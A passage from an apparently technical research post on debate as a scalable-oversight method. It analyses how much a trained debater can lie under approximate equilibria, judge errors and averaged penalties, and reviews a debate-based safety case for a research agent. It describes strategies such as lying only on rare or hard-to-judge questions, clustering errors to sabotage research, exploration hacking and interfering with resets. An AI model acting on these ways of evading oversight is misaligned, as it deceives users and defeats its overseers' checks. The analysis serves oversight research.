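Each additional split divides Δ by ρ. With ρ = 4 and a slack of 0.001, the general bound limits errors to 3.2% at depth 1, 12.8% at depth 2 and 51.2% at depth 3. At depth 4 the bound exceeds 100%, so a slack that keeps debaters honest in shallow debates can allow them to lie constantly in deep ones.

The order of limits matters unless ρ is 1, as with Radner's cartel. The stake on the judge's ruling is always 1, but the reward for a correct answer shrinks as the number of splits grows, much as the average loss from cooperating to the end shrinks in a longer prisoner's dilemma.

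Δ shrinks more slowly with the length of the full argument than the loss in the prisoner's dilemma does with the number of rounds. If each split produces ten subclaims, adding one level makes the argument ten times as long and reduces Δ to a quarter of its size. Playing ten times as many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma reduces the average loss from cooperating to the end to a tenth.

### Whether honest arguments are stable enough

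*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explained the first version of the protocol in plain language. In the comments, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but doubted that it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. The protocol can reject an obfuscated argument, but so could a judge who rejected every argument that might be obfuscated. The original problem was to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are equally long and fragile. Barnes thought the protocol didn't solve the examples from 2020. Geoffrey Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment.

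In the first version, errors had to shrink on the way up. Barnes also called this stability condition "pretty strong", because it excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected version admits such arguments, but with a very small reward gap. For a proof with ten necessary parts at each of five splits, the reward for honesty is one millionth of the stake on the judge's ruling. Barnes suggested that what matters is how quickly the debate produces evidence of who is being dishonest, and that this depends on both the size and the stability of the argument. Δ measures something very similar.

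Irving replied that Alice must also know the correct answers to her own subclaims. Without this requirement, one could use algebra to rewrite almost any problem to have plenty of redundant evidence, even if neither debater could evaluate that evidence.

Nobody knows how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau proposed testing this with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof, and a dishonest debater could offer the judge a different but correct one. Pfau noted that it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

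The first version of the paper proposed stabilising arguments by collecting several independent pieces of evidence for each judgement and taking a majority vote. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* shows what happens if the pieces tend to be wrong together. Suppose each piece is wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of 11 pieces is wrong less than once in a billion cases. If all the pieces depend on the same faulty source, they are all wrong at once, and the majority is wrong 1% of the time however many pieces we add. A judge who checks the pieces one by one sees the same 1% error rate in both cases. Even with a correlation of only 0.01 between errors, no amount of evidence is worth more than about 100 independent pieces.

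The July 2026 version no longer includes the majority-vote theorem, and its definition of stability already allows for errors that occur together. A blind spot in the judge is a different problem, because if people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, the judge will reward the wrong debater even when the argument is stable. Irving similarly noted in the comments on the 2025 post that systematic human bias can make the answer wrong even if people evaluate every part of the argument, so it can cause harm before the choice of debate protocol matters.

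Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes the two have access to the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger model, she may make arguments that Bob can't defend against. Bob then can't use the strategy that punishes her errors, so the bound on her error rate doesn't apply.

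## Whether making honesty a dominant strategy closes the gap

A dominant strategy does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the opponent does. In the lying game, honesty was Alice's best choice only if Bob checked often enough. If honesty were dominant, she would have no reason to lie even if training left Bob far from optimal play. In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a debate protocol with this property, for the same kind of stable arguments that prover-estimator debate requires. But dominance only means that honesty is never worse than lying, so how often a near-optimal debater can lie still depends on how much better honesty is.

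### The October 2026 protocol

The rules fix the number of subclaims per split (q), the number of splits (d) and a limit on sensitivity (ρ).

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question.
2. She splits it into q subclaims and states whether each is true. If these answers don't imply her answer to the main question, she loses at once.
3. Bob tests whether the split is too sensitive. He gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn Alice's conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. Among all such weightings he finds the one with the smallest total. If that total exceeds ρ, Alice loses.
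4. Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and Alice splits it in the same way.
5. After d splits, the judge answers the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

In the literature review, the majority claim can be false only if Alice has misreported at least 17 of the 66 papers she counts as support. Bob therefore gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 no weight. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9, which is within a limit of ρ = 4. Bob then picks one of the 66 at random. If the majority claim is false, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly more than one in four, of picking a misreported paper.

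The weights need not be equal. Suppose a claim requires subclaim A and at least one of B and C, and Alice says that all three are true. Reversing A overturns the claim, and so does reversing both B and C. Bob gives A a weight of 1 and gives B and C 1/2 each, for a total of 2. He then picks A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C a quarter of the time. If the claim is false, he has at least an even chance of picking a subclaim that Alice got wrong.

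Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not know which ones are false, so an obfuscated argument gives Alice no extra protection. With ten subclaims, he has at most 1,023 sets of them to consider, which is routine for a computer.

### Why a false answer can lose

Li and colleagues prove that an honest Alice always wins if she can find the splits, she knows the correct answer to every subclaim that comes up, and no split has a sensitivity above ρ. Her answers are then always consistent with one another, Bob's test never rejects them, and the judge agrees with her at the end.

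They also prove that a false answer loses a single run with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever Alice does. Suppose her current answer is wrong and her split passes both tests. Some of her answers to the subclaims must be wrong, since correct ones would imply the correct conclusion. Correcting all the wrong ones would overturn her conclusion, so their combined weight is at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice must then defend a wrong answer to a smaller question, and the same reasoning applies to the next split. With probability at least 1/ρ^d, she either fails a test or has to defend a wrong answer in front of the judge.

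This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate is an average over questions.

### Dominant but nearly tied

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest Alice wins every debate, but a dishonest one can win 1,023 out of 1,024. The reward gap Δ may therefore be only 1/1024, slightly less than 0.001. That is four times the gap in prover-estimator debate, but with a slack ε of 0.001, Alice can still answer every question wrongly and count as near-optimal. The general bound on her error rate is 2ε/Δ, so keeping the rate within 5% requires a slack of at most 0.000024.

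A higher limit on sensitivity allows more arguments but reduces the penalty for lying. A proof that depends on all ten subclaims at each of five splits has a sensitivity of 10, so the limit must be at least 10. The penalty for a lie may then be only 1/100,000, the same as under random checking.

Economists have met a similar problem in designing auctions and other rules that give people a reason to report their preferences truthfully. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) discusses rules that satisfy differential privacy, which means that no single report can change the outcome much. Nobody can then gain much by misreporting, so truth-telling is approximately dominant, but so is every other report. In the debate protocol, honesty is exactly dominant, but Alice's honesty affects the outcome almost as little as a single report does under those rules. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents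 that Value Privacy* (2011) makes the related point that even exact truthfulness guarantees people only a weak preference for the truth, because a lie might leave them no worse off.

Pai and Roth describe a remedy for sales of digital goods such as software. The seller computes a single price from the bids in a way that satisfies differential privacy, and everyone who bid at least that price must buy. A buyer who exaggerates may have to pay more than the product is worth to them. Debate has no equivalent, because the user bears the consequences of a false answer, while the debater loses reward only if the judge finds the error.

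### What dominance means for each debater

Honesty is dominant for Alice because it wins every time, and no strategy can do better. But it isn't strictly better than dishonesty against every strategy Bob might use. If Bob always picked the first subclaim, Alice could put her errors in the others and also win every time.

The result also depends on the three conditions for an honest win. If every argument Alice can find for the true answer is too sensitive, arguing for it honestly always loses. Honesty is then her worst choice, since a false answer that she can support with acceptable splits might still win 1,023 times out of 1,024.

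Li and colleagues describe honesty as dominant for both debaters, but for Bob this holds only in a looser sense. He loses whatever he does if Alice is honest. If she lies, choosing subclaims by weight guarantees him at least a 1/ρ^d chance of winning, but this may not be his best reply. For example, if he knew of one paper that Alice had misreported, he would do better to pick it.

When Alice is honest, then, Bob's reward gives him no reason to learn to sample correctly, and if he samples badly, lying may reduce Alice's reward by even less than 1/1024. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) found a similar failure in a simulated second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy in this auction. Two learning algorithms bid for an item worth 1 to one and 0.5 to the other. Truthful bids would have produced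 a price of 0.5, but the average price was about 0.27. The auction has other equilibria in which the bidder with the lower value bids below that value, and since that bidder loses anyway, it has little to gain by bidding more.

Debate designers can avoid Bob's version of this problem if the rule connecting the subclaims to the main claim is explicit. An ordinary program can then test the splits and do the sampling, so only Alice's slack matters. The limit on her error rate falls from 2ε/Δ to ε/Δ, so a slack of 0.000049, still far below 0.001, would keep errors within 5%.

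### Repeating the debate

Li and colleagues propose running the protocol many times on the same answer to catch false answers more reliably. Suppose Alice has to win every run to win the match. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, she wins all n runs with a false answer with probability at most (1023/1024)^n. This bound falls to 5% after 3,072 runs, while an honest Alice still wins with certainty. The reward gap for the whole match is therefore at least 0.95, and a slack of 0.02 limits Alice's error rate to about 4%.

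The judge makes one decision per run, so checking a single answer this way takes 3,072 decisions. That is far fewer than judging all 100,000 basic steps of the argument would take, but it is a lot of human work for one training question. Li and colleagues present the choice of ρ as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and limiting the computation needed to verify them.

### A judge who errs once in a thousand decisions

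In their theorems, the judge cannot be mistaken, because the judge's answers to the final subclaims define what is correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, contrast this approach with their own, in which a person may carry out a check wrongly. They study a single model answering a person's challenges rather than a debate, but in both settings each extra check makes a false claim less likely to survive and gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected.

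Suppose the judge gets one decision in 1,000 wrong at random. An honest Alice then wins all 3,072 runs with probability 0.999^3072, or 4.6%. She loses 95.4% of matches, about as many as a liar would lose with a perfect judge. With the imperfect judge, a liar loses 99.8% of matches, so the reward gap falls from 0.95 to 0.044.

Changing the length of the match doesn't solve this. An honest Alice wins at least 95% of the time only if the match has no more than 51 runs, but catching 95% of lies takes about 1,500. The reward gap peaks at only 0.25, at about 700 runs. With the match kept at 3,072 runs, an honest Alice would win 95% of the time only if the judge erred no more than about once in 60,000 decisions.

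A better rule would allow Alice some losses. Before this judge, she loses 0.1% of runs if she is honest and about 0.2% if she lies, so after enough runs the number of losses shows whether she is lying. The next table gives the approximate number of runs needed to catch 95% of lies while an honest Alice wins at least 95% of matches. It assumes that a lying Alice would lose 1 in 1024 runs before a perfect judge.

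| Judge's error rate | Runs needed | Losses at which Alice loses the match | Expected losses if honest | Expected losses if lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,067 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,850 | 3 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16,500 | 24 | 16.5 | 32.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 122,500 | 1,283 | 1,225 | 1,342 |

With an error rate of 1 in 100, the judge has to make more decisions than the argument has basic steps. Checking deeper arguments also takes many more runs. When most losses come from the judge's mistakes, the number of runs grows roughly with the square of ρ^d. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a sixth split would raise the number of runs from 16,500 to about 204,000.

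If different people's mistakes are independent, they can be managed with far fewer decisions. Alice still loses the match if she loses one run, but whenever the judge rules against her, two more people answer the same question and the majority decides. An honest Alice then loses about two runs in a million, or about 0.6% of matches with 3,072 runs. The extra opinions add only about six decisions to an average match.

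This does not work for questions that most people get wrong, because the two extra people are likely to repeat the mistake. The threshold rule could still work if Alice reached such questions only by chance, but she chooses the splits and may be able to steer the debate toward them. If the judge's mistakes at the end favour her, she might lose nothing by lying.

*dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes letting Bob use a classifier to pick a small share of questions and overrule the human answers to them. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would hold up even if that share of the answers were wrong. But the post points out that the share depends on which questions one counts. People may be wrong on only 0.1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may concentrate on those questions.

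For some kinds of work, even careful judges may not reach an error rate of 1 in 1,000. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that current protocols assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, although experts are likely to disagree about some subtasks in alignment research. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI judges decided which debater was defending the correct answer to questions about scientific and technological discoveries. In one condition, GPT-5.2 was right 90.4% of the time after the debate and Claude Sonnet 4 79%. Those error rates are roughly 100 to 200 times 1 in 1,000, although these judges decided whole questions, and the last subclaim of a long debate should be easier to judge.

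### The fewest human judgements that could suffice

No protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, learning what a person would decide only by asking. By Li and colleagues' limit, m judgements can then guarantee a gap of at most m/ρ^d, provided that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different. The limit holds even if the judge and an honest Bob act as a single checker who can see the whole argument.

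In the literature review, suppose the checker can examine only one of the 66 papers that Alice counts as support. However the checker chooses, some group of 17 papers includes the chosen one with probability at most 17/66. If Alice has misreported exactly those 17, the checker finds nothing wrong with probability at least 49/66. The chances of catching a misreport multiply across splits, so with ρ = 4 and d = 5 a single judgement can't guarantee a gap of more than 1/1024. The October 2026 protocol guarantees exactly this gap, so it is the best possible for a single judgement.

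Any such protocol needs at least 0.95 × ρ^d judgements to reach a gap of 0.95. The next table compares this minimum, for ρ = 4, with repeated runs of the October 2026 protocol before a perfect judge.

| Depth (d) | How often a lie can win a single run | Runs that catch 95% of lies | Minimum for any black-box protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 11 | 4 |
| 2 | 93.8% | 47 | 16 |
| 3 | 98.4% | 191 | 61 |
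| 4 | 99.6% | 766 | 244 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 3,067 | 973 |

A better protocol could therefore save at most about two thirds of the judgements at depth 5, which is less than the three quarters saved by reducing the depth by one split.

Random audits don't avoid the limit either, because the proof depends only on the average number of judgements. Suppose the trainers run the full 3,072 debates on a random 1% of questions and trust Alice on the rest. They use about 31 judgements per question on average, and lying lowers Alice's average payoff by 0.0095. Using 31 judgements on every question would lower a liar's payoff by about 0.03. For lying to lower the average payoff by 0.5, the trainers need at least 512 judgements per question.

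Larger fines for lost runs wouldn't help, because they would scale up Alice's slack along with the cost of a lie.

A less demanding remedy has to drop one of the assumptions behind the limit. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the limit because Bob can predict human judgements without asking for them, but the debaters then have to work through all 100,000 steps.

One could also assume more about the argument or about human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) constructs protocols in which one model convinces a checker without an opponent. If changing a small share of the human answers never alters the result, these protocols need roughly the inverse of that share in human judgements. This helps with shallow arguments, but each added layer of majority voting makes the result easier to change. In the literature review, reversing about one sixth of the papers overturns the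 majority. With five nested votes of this kind, reversing one final answer in 7,776 can change the result, so this approach would also need thousands of judgements.

Chen, Kalai and Xi need only one query if the dishonest model has limited computing power and the source of the answers can be written as a low-degree polynomial, a fairly simple algebraic formula. A database can be written this way. Li and colleagues think it implausible that such algebraic methods could work for human judgements, because the methods would require something like access to the code that produces those judgements. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would help, and whether a protocol could do better by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

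## Rare lies and the averaging of losses over questions and moves

The bounds so far limit how often a near-optimal debater can lie, but not which questions it lies about. Slack is a difference in average payoff, taken over every question in the pool and every way a debate can unfold. In the game that Brown-Cohen and colleagues define, for example, play begins by drawing a question at random, and a debater must use one strategy for all questions. A debater can therefore be close to optimal overall but far from optimal on a few questions, or in a few positions within a debate.

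### Two ways to dilute a large loss

Suppose a false answer lowers Alice's chance of winning by Δ = 0.5, and she lies on 1 question in 500. Her average win rate falls by 0.5/500, or 0.001. With a slack of ε = 0.001, she counts as near-optimal even though she loses half a win on average each time she lies. In an ε-equilibrium, Bob may fall short too, so she can lie on up to 2ε/Δ of the questions, or 1 in 250.

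Alice loses the same amount whichever questions she lies about. She could lie at random, or she could lie whenever someone asks about the security of a particular computer system, as long as such questions make up no more than 1 in 500 of those asked. Her reward depends on the judge's verdict, not on the harm a false answer does to the user.

Trainers who know which topics matter most can ask about them more often. If they raise the share of security questions from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10, lying on all of them lowers Alice's average payoff by 0.05, so a slack of 0.001 allows her to lie on only 2% of them. This works only for dangers the trainers have thought of.

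Alice can also choose to lie on the questions where she loses least by it. Suppose the loss from a lie is 0.5 on 99% of questions but only 0.01 on the other 1%, where the judge has trouble following the rebuttal. Lying on that whole 1% uses 0.0001 of her 0.001 slack, and the remaining 0.0009 lets her lie on another 0.18% of questions. She can therefore lie on nearly 1.2% of questions. Dividing her slack by the average loss from a lie, about 0.495, would give a limit of only 0.2%.

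Losses in rare positions, meaning particular sequences of statements, also barely affect the average. If a position comes up once in 10,000 debates, a blunder there lowers Alice's overall win probability by at most 0.0001, even if it turns a certain win into a certain loss. A slack of 0.001 allows ten such blunders.

The effect of Alice's blunder depends on why the position is rare. If chance decides whether it arises, as when the protocol picks a subclaim at random, Bob can't exploit the blunder more often. If it is rare only because Bob seldom makes the statement that leads to it, he could make that statement every time and win, so the two strategies would be far from an equilibrium. But Alice can safely waste an advantage that a bad move by Bob has given her. If a statement would normally lower Bob's chance of winning by 0.3, she can give back up to 0.3 in reply without giving him a reason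 to make the statement.

The arithmetic resembles that of the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who doesn't defect in the last round gives up 2 points, or an average of 0.02 per round. In debate, the loss is averaged over many questions and positions rather than rounds.

### Slack at each move

Mailath and colleagues propose a stricter standard, contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium. It requires that after any sequence of moves the rules allow, even one the players' strategies would never produce, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy from that point on. The gain is measured at its full value at that point. Because the new strategy may change every later move, a player can't meet the standard by spreading one large loss over many small mistakes.

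Radner's approximate equilibria also had to hold after every history, but he measured gains by their effect on the payoff for the whole game. Mailath and colleagues show how much this matters with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2 points per round, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player loses 1. If players value a point in the next round at 0.95 of a point now, the extra point from defecting in round 100 is worth only about 0.006 at the start. Two players who each cooperate until the other defects are therefore within 0.01 of optimal by Radner's measure. By the contemporaneous standard, however, defecting in round 100 gains a full point. For any ε below 1, this standard requires players who don't randomise to defect in every round, however long the game lasts, so the order of limits no longer matters in this example.

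The gain has to be counted in full. Radner also considered measuring it from the moment of decision and averaging it over the remaining rounds, but Mailath and colleagues point out that this still permits long cooperation. With the payoffs used earlier, where a well-timed defection gains 2 points, players with a slack of 0.02 could cooperate for the first 901 rounds of a 1,000-round game. In round 901, 100 rounds remain, counting that one, so the 2 points average 0.02 per round.

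Another of their examples has only one player, who decides in each round whether to continue or stop. Continuing loses no points, while stopping loses 1 point and ends the game, so the player should never stop. With the same discounting and a slack of 0.01, a plan to stop after 90 rounds is near-optimal when judged from the start. The contemporaneous standard rules it out for any ε below 1. Since there is no opponent, the zero-sum property can't prevent this kind of error.

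A player in a zero-sum game can meet a similar standard. *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* (2022) considers games in which the players' moves and chance together determine the next position. It proves that for every positive ε, each player has a strategy that, from every position, comes within ε of the best payoff they can guarantee from there. *Submixing and Shift-invariant Stochastic Games* (2014) calls such strategies ε-subgame-perfect.

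### What the stricter standard adds to debate

Mailath and colleagues note that their standard coincides with Radner's when players don't discount. A debate decided by a single verdict involves no discounting, so the useful requirement is that play be near-optimal after every history, including after the question is drawn. The next table shows how far Alice falls short of optimal play, under three measures of slack, when Bob does his best to catch her.

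| What Alice does | On average over debates | At the move, before she randomises | At the move, after she randomises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a lie that costs 0.5 on 1 chosen question in 500 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tells a lie that costs 0.5 with probability 1/500 on every question | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Loses a won position that arises once in 10,000 debates | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Tells a lie that costs 1/1024 on every question | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

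With a limit of 0.001 at each move, Alice can no longer lie on the questions she chooses or blunder in the rare position. If honesty and Bob's punishment work on every question, the proof of the general bound also applies to each question separately. A debater who doesn't randomise then can't give a wrong answer to any question whose reward gap is more than 2ε.

The second row of the table shows a loophole that Mailath and colleagues discuss. A strategy that gives a very bad move a small probability has only a small expected loss, so it passes. They credit a referee with suggesting that the random draw be treated as an earlier move, with slack measured after it. For a language model, this would mean assessing each answer it gives instead of the probabilities from which it samples.

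A lie passes every version of the test if Alice loses little each time she tells it. The lie in the last row has the smallest loss a false answer can have in the October 2026 protocol with ρ = 4 and d = 5, so measuring slack at each move would not stop Alice from telling it on every question.

Once she has answered the main question wrongly, her later lies in that protocol may not reduce her chance of winning. Correct answers to all the subclaims would contradict her first answer and lose the debate at once, while a false one may still win. Lying is then her best move, so only her opening answer counts as a mistake.

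Mailath and colleagues also prove that non-random strategies meeting their standard are exactly optimal, after every history, in some game whose rewards differ from the original game's by less than ε/2. In debate, the standard allows only lies that would be optimal under a slightly different judge.

Trainers would find the standard hard to check or enforce. If a position arises once in 10,000 debates, a run of 10,000 training debates has a 37% chance of never reaching it. The reward then can't correct a blunder in that position.

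A guarantee about each question also requires a protocol that penalises lies on each question. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is average-case, because Bob's estimates need to be accurate only on average over the pool. In the earlier example, Alice could gain up to 0.0000024 on average from his errors, so he could be wrong enough to give her a full point on 1 question in a million. A false answer to that question might earn her more than a true one, and a stricter measure of slack then wouldn't discourage it. Li and colleagues prove a worst-case guarantee, under which a false answer to any question risks defeat. Honesty is then Alice's best strategy on every question for which she has a suitable argument, but training may not produce a debater that follows it. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, lying on 1 question in 500 may lower her average win rate by only 0.000002. Trainers would need both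 a worst-case protocol and a slack on each question smaller than the loss from lying on it to exclude every lie.

### A safety case that allows for some errors

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. They accept that debate training would leave some errors, and look for a setting where those errors could be tolerated. Their argument has four main claims.

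1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate equilibrium.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share from rising past a set limit.
4. With so few mistakes, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The equilibrium in the first claim is between policies, and a policy determines how a model behaves in all debates. The debaters are in equilibrium when neither could raise its expected payoff by switching policies. Slack is therefore an average over debates here too, and the second claim limits how many mistakes occur but not where they occur. The first claim also requires evidence against exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them.

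The fourth claim relies on a condition from *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021). A situation is low-stakes if no small group of decisions can matter much. Average performance is then good enough, because developers can keep retraining the system on the decisions it faces before its mistakes add up to much.

In the formal version, let H be the most harm a single decision can do, k the delay before retraining, counted in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the system's total loss relative to an aligned one should be at most about Hk√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. Christiano argues that this is a reasonable expectation for neural networks but can prove it only for simpler models.

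Buhl and colleagues add a term, HγT, for the mistakes that remain in approximate equilibrium, where γ is the error rate. It grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T, while the first term, which covers the delay in retraining, grows more slowly. With k = 10 and γ = 0.4%, and ignoring constant factors, the first term is 10,000H after a million decisions and the second is 4,000H. After 100 million decisions they are 100,000H and 400,000H, so the remaining errors matter more than the delay in retraining.

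To keep the stakes low, Buhl and colleagues place the agent in an offline datacentre. Developers send it questions, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and then reset the datacentre. Since nobody can tell where the judge's verdicts fail, Buhl and colleagues assume that every mistake does as much harm as possible, as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it. They then argue that sabotage would require more bad actions than the agent can take in one run.

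As a further check on the finished paper, developers train another version of the model to debate questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. They hold this debate several times and use the paper only if it passes every time.

### If the agent chooses when to err

Suppose the agent takes 500 actions per run, has an error rate of 0.4%, and needs ten bad actions to sabotage the research. It makes two errors per run on average. If errors occur independently, about 1 run in 23,000 contains ten or more. But an agent that makes ten errors in one run out of five and none in the others has the same error rate and sabotages 20% of its runs.

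An average error rate alone can't rule out sabotage. To keep the chance of sabotage below 1 in 1,000 for any pattern of errors, the error rate would have to be at most 0.002%. With a reward gap of 0.5, the general bound guarantees that error rate only if the slack is at most 0.000005.

Buhl and colleagues would support this step by calculating the expected number of bad actions from estimates of the error rate, the number of actions and the number that sabotage requires. They say the argument works only if each run is isolated, since errors could otherwise accumulate across runs. The agent might interfere with the reset, or copies of it might coordinate without communicating because they share an underlying model. A policy that errs only on certain research topics would concentrate its errors in one run without any such interference or coordination.

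If an agent lies rarely but chooses when to lie, the safety case therefore rests mainly on the fourth claim, that a single run can't contain enough bad actions to do serious damage. Debate limits only the average number of errors, so the datacentre has to be set up so that even a badly timed cluster of them is harmless. Continued training helps if the judge catches the lies, but Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about an agent that lies where the judge can't catch it.

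Repeating the final check helps against random failures. If each debate has an independent one-in-two chance of missing a false claim, ten debates all miss it about once in 1,000 cases. But if the checking model always misses the same kind of claim, or chooses to pass it, ten debates are no better than one. The check may also miss statements that are true but misleading. Buhl and colleagues hope to catch some of these by holding debates about the agent's actions while it prepares the paper.

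### High-stakes use

Buhl and colleagues say their sketch works only in low-stakes settings, where it takes many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because developers can't rely on retraining to correct a system after a few errors have already done great harm. Buhl and colleagues expect the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet the low-stakes condition, but they think early systems could do valuable alignment research under careful restrictions.

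They hope to extend the argument in two ways. First, they could apply something like online training to candidate actions before the agent carries any out. Generating many candidates might then reduce the harm from errors, though they don't expect this to repair the fourth claim completely. Second, the evidence for the first two claims might support more than a limit on the error rate. For example, people may be less likely to misjudge the most harmful actions, so the remaining errors would be minor.

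This second hope requires the most harmful lies to reduce reward the most. That would make such lies rarer, but a slack of 0.001 still allows a lie that loses 0.5 on 1 question in 250. If one such lie could cause a catastrophe, a limit on the average loss would not be enough. Christiano treats catastrophes as a separate problem, and warns that even low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster if people don't understand what the AI is doing.

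In 2026 Irving, Pfau and others founded Resolution, a nonprofit that seeks theoretical grounds for confidence in AI systems before anyone builds superintelligence. One of its goals is to prove that protocols such as debate converge to a "tolerably low chance of unsafe behavior" with enough training and data. Such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Rather than try to prove them for neural networks, Resolution plans to make assumptions about the training process and bring practice as close to those assumptions as possible.

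## Whether training brings debaters close enough to optimal play

The limits on dishonesty derived so far depend on how much slack training leaves, and no theorem guarantees that this slack becomes small when neural networks learn to debate. The closest results are about simpler learners that play the same game many times. Even those learners could need hundreds of billions of debates to reach the slack of 0.0000024 from the prover-estimator example.

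### From regret to slack

A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned over a series of rounds by using the best fixed strategy throughout. Suppose Alice changes strategy as she learns and wins 48% of 10,000 debates. If the best fixed strategy would have won 49% against the same sequence of opposing strategies, her average regret is 0.01 per debate.

In a zero-sum game, low regret on both sides produces near-optimal play. Let w be Alice's average win rate while both debaters learn. Let ā be the strategy of picking one of Alice's past strategies at random before each debate, and let b̄ be the same for Bob. If Alice's average regret is at most r, no strategy can win more than w + r against b̄. If Bob's is at most r, no strategy can hold ā below w − r. Therefore

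(most Alice could win against b̄) − (least that ā guarantees) ≤ 2r.

The left side is the Nash gap, so the debaters' possible gains from switching strategies sum to at most 2r. Their strategies therefore form an ε-equilibrium with ε = 2r, and Alice's error rate is at most 2r/Δ, where Δ is the reward gap.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) count wrong answers directly in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Their debaters don't know what will convince the judge and have to learn it from verdicts. The paper uses a stricter form of regret, which for Alice is the number of debates she loses and for Bob is the number he loses when he could have won. A wrong answer always gives Bob a way to win, so it adds to Alice's regret if Bob wins and to his own if he loses. If, over 10,000 debates, Alice loses 30 and Bob misses 50 chances to win, at most 80 answers were wrong.

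Minimising losses instead of regret can fail completely. In one of the paper's examples, Alice repeatedly answers the same yes-or-no question and supports her answer with either a decisive argument, which proves the right answer whatever Bob replies, or a weak one, where Bob's reply decides the verdict. She picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps them until she loses. If Bob always challenges her, she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. If he always replies in her favour, a quarter of the time she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, and she keeps giving that answer for ever because she never loses. Always replying in her favour still minimises Bob's worst-case loss, because against the decisive argument he loses every round whatever he does.

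### How many debates low regret takes

Standard algorithms reduce average regret in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. If slack falls at that rate, reaching a slack of 0.0000024 would take about 1.7 × 10¹¹ rounds, ignoring constant factors. Doubly-efficient debate with variable judgements could tolerate a slack of 0.005, about 2,000 times larger, which would take 40,000 rounds.

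The full bound on average regret is proportional to √(ln N / T), where N is the number of strategies and T is the number of rounds. In *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) suggested that a debate might have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, counting every possible sequence of words. The natural logarithm of that number is about 693, which raises the number of rounds required to roughly 10¹⁴.

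Some algorithms have faster rates. If all players use a particular one, total regret grows only as (log T)⁴ log N, so average regret falls almost as fast as 1/T. But at 10¹¹ rounds, (ln T)⁴ is about 410,000, which is more than √T, so this bound improves on the slower one only when T is even larger. Other methods for two-player zero-sum games need a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, or about 410,000 here. The algorithm of Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm needs κ ln(1/ε) steps, where κ is a condition measure. If the penalty for a wrong answer can be as small as 1/4096, κ is at least 4,096 and the algorithm needs at least 53,000 steps.

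These smaller numbers are step counts for an algorithm that works with the whole payoff table. A table with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows is too large to write down or update.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, proposed an early way to handle the size of the table. They suppose that an AI model can act as an oracle, a procedure that finds the best reply to the strategies played so far. Even with exact best replies, an efficient algorithm's regret can grow with √N, which is 2⁵⁰⁰ here. If the oracle adds suitable random noise to the payoffs before choosing, regret grows only as √(T ln N). In small debate experiments, added noise improved the outcome in some settings. But the theorem requires the oracle to find the best of all possible replies to the noisy payoffs, which training a language model doesn't guarantee.

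### Why neural networks fall outside the theorems

The regret theorems assume that a learner can shift probability freely between strategies. Gradient descent changes a network's weights, and each change affects its behaviour on many questions at once. The win rate isn't linear in the weights, so training can stop at a point where no small change helps either debater, even though a larger one would.

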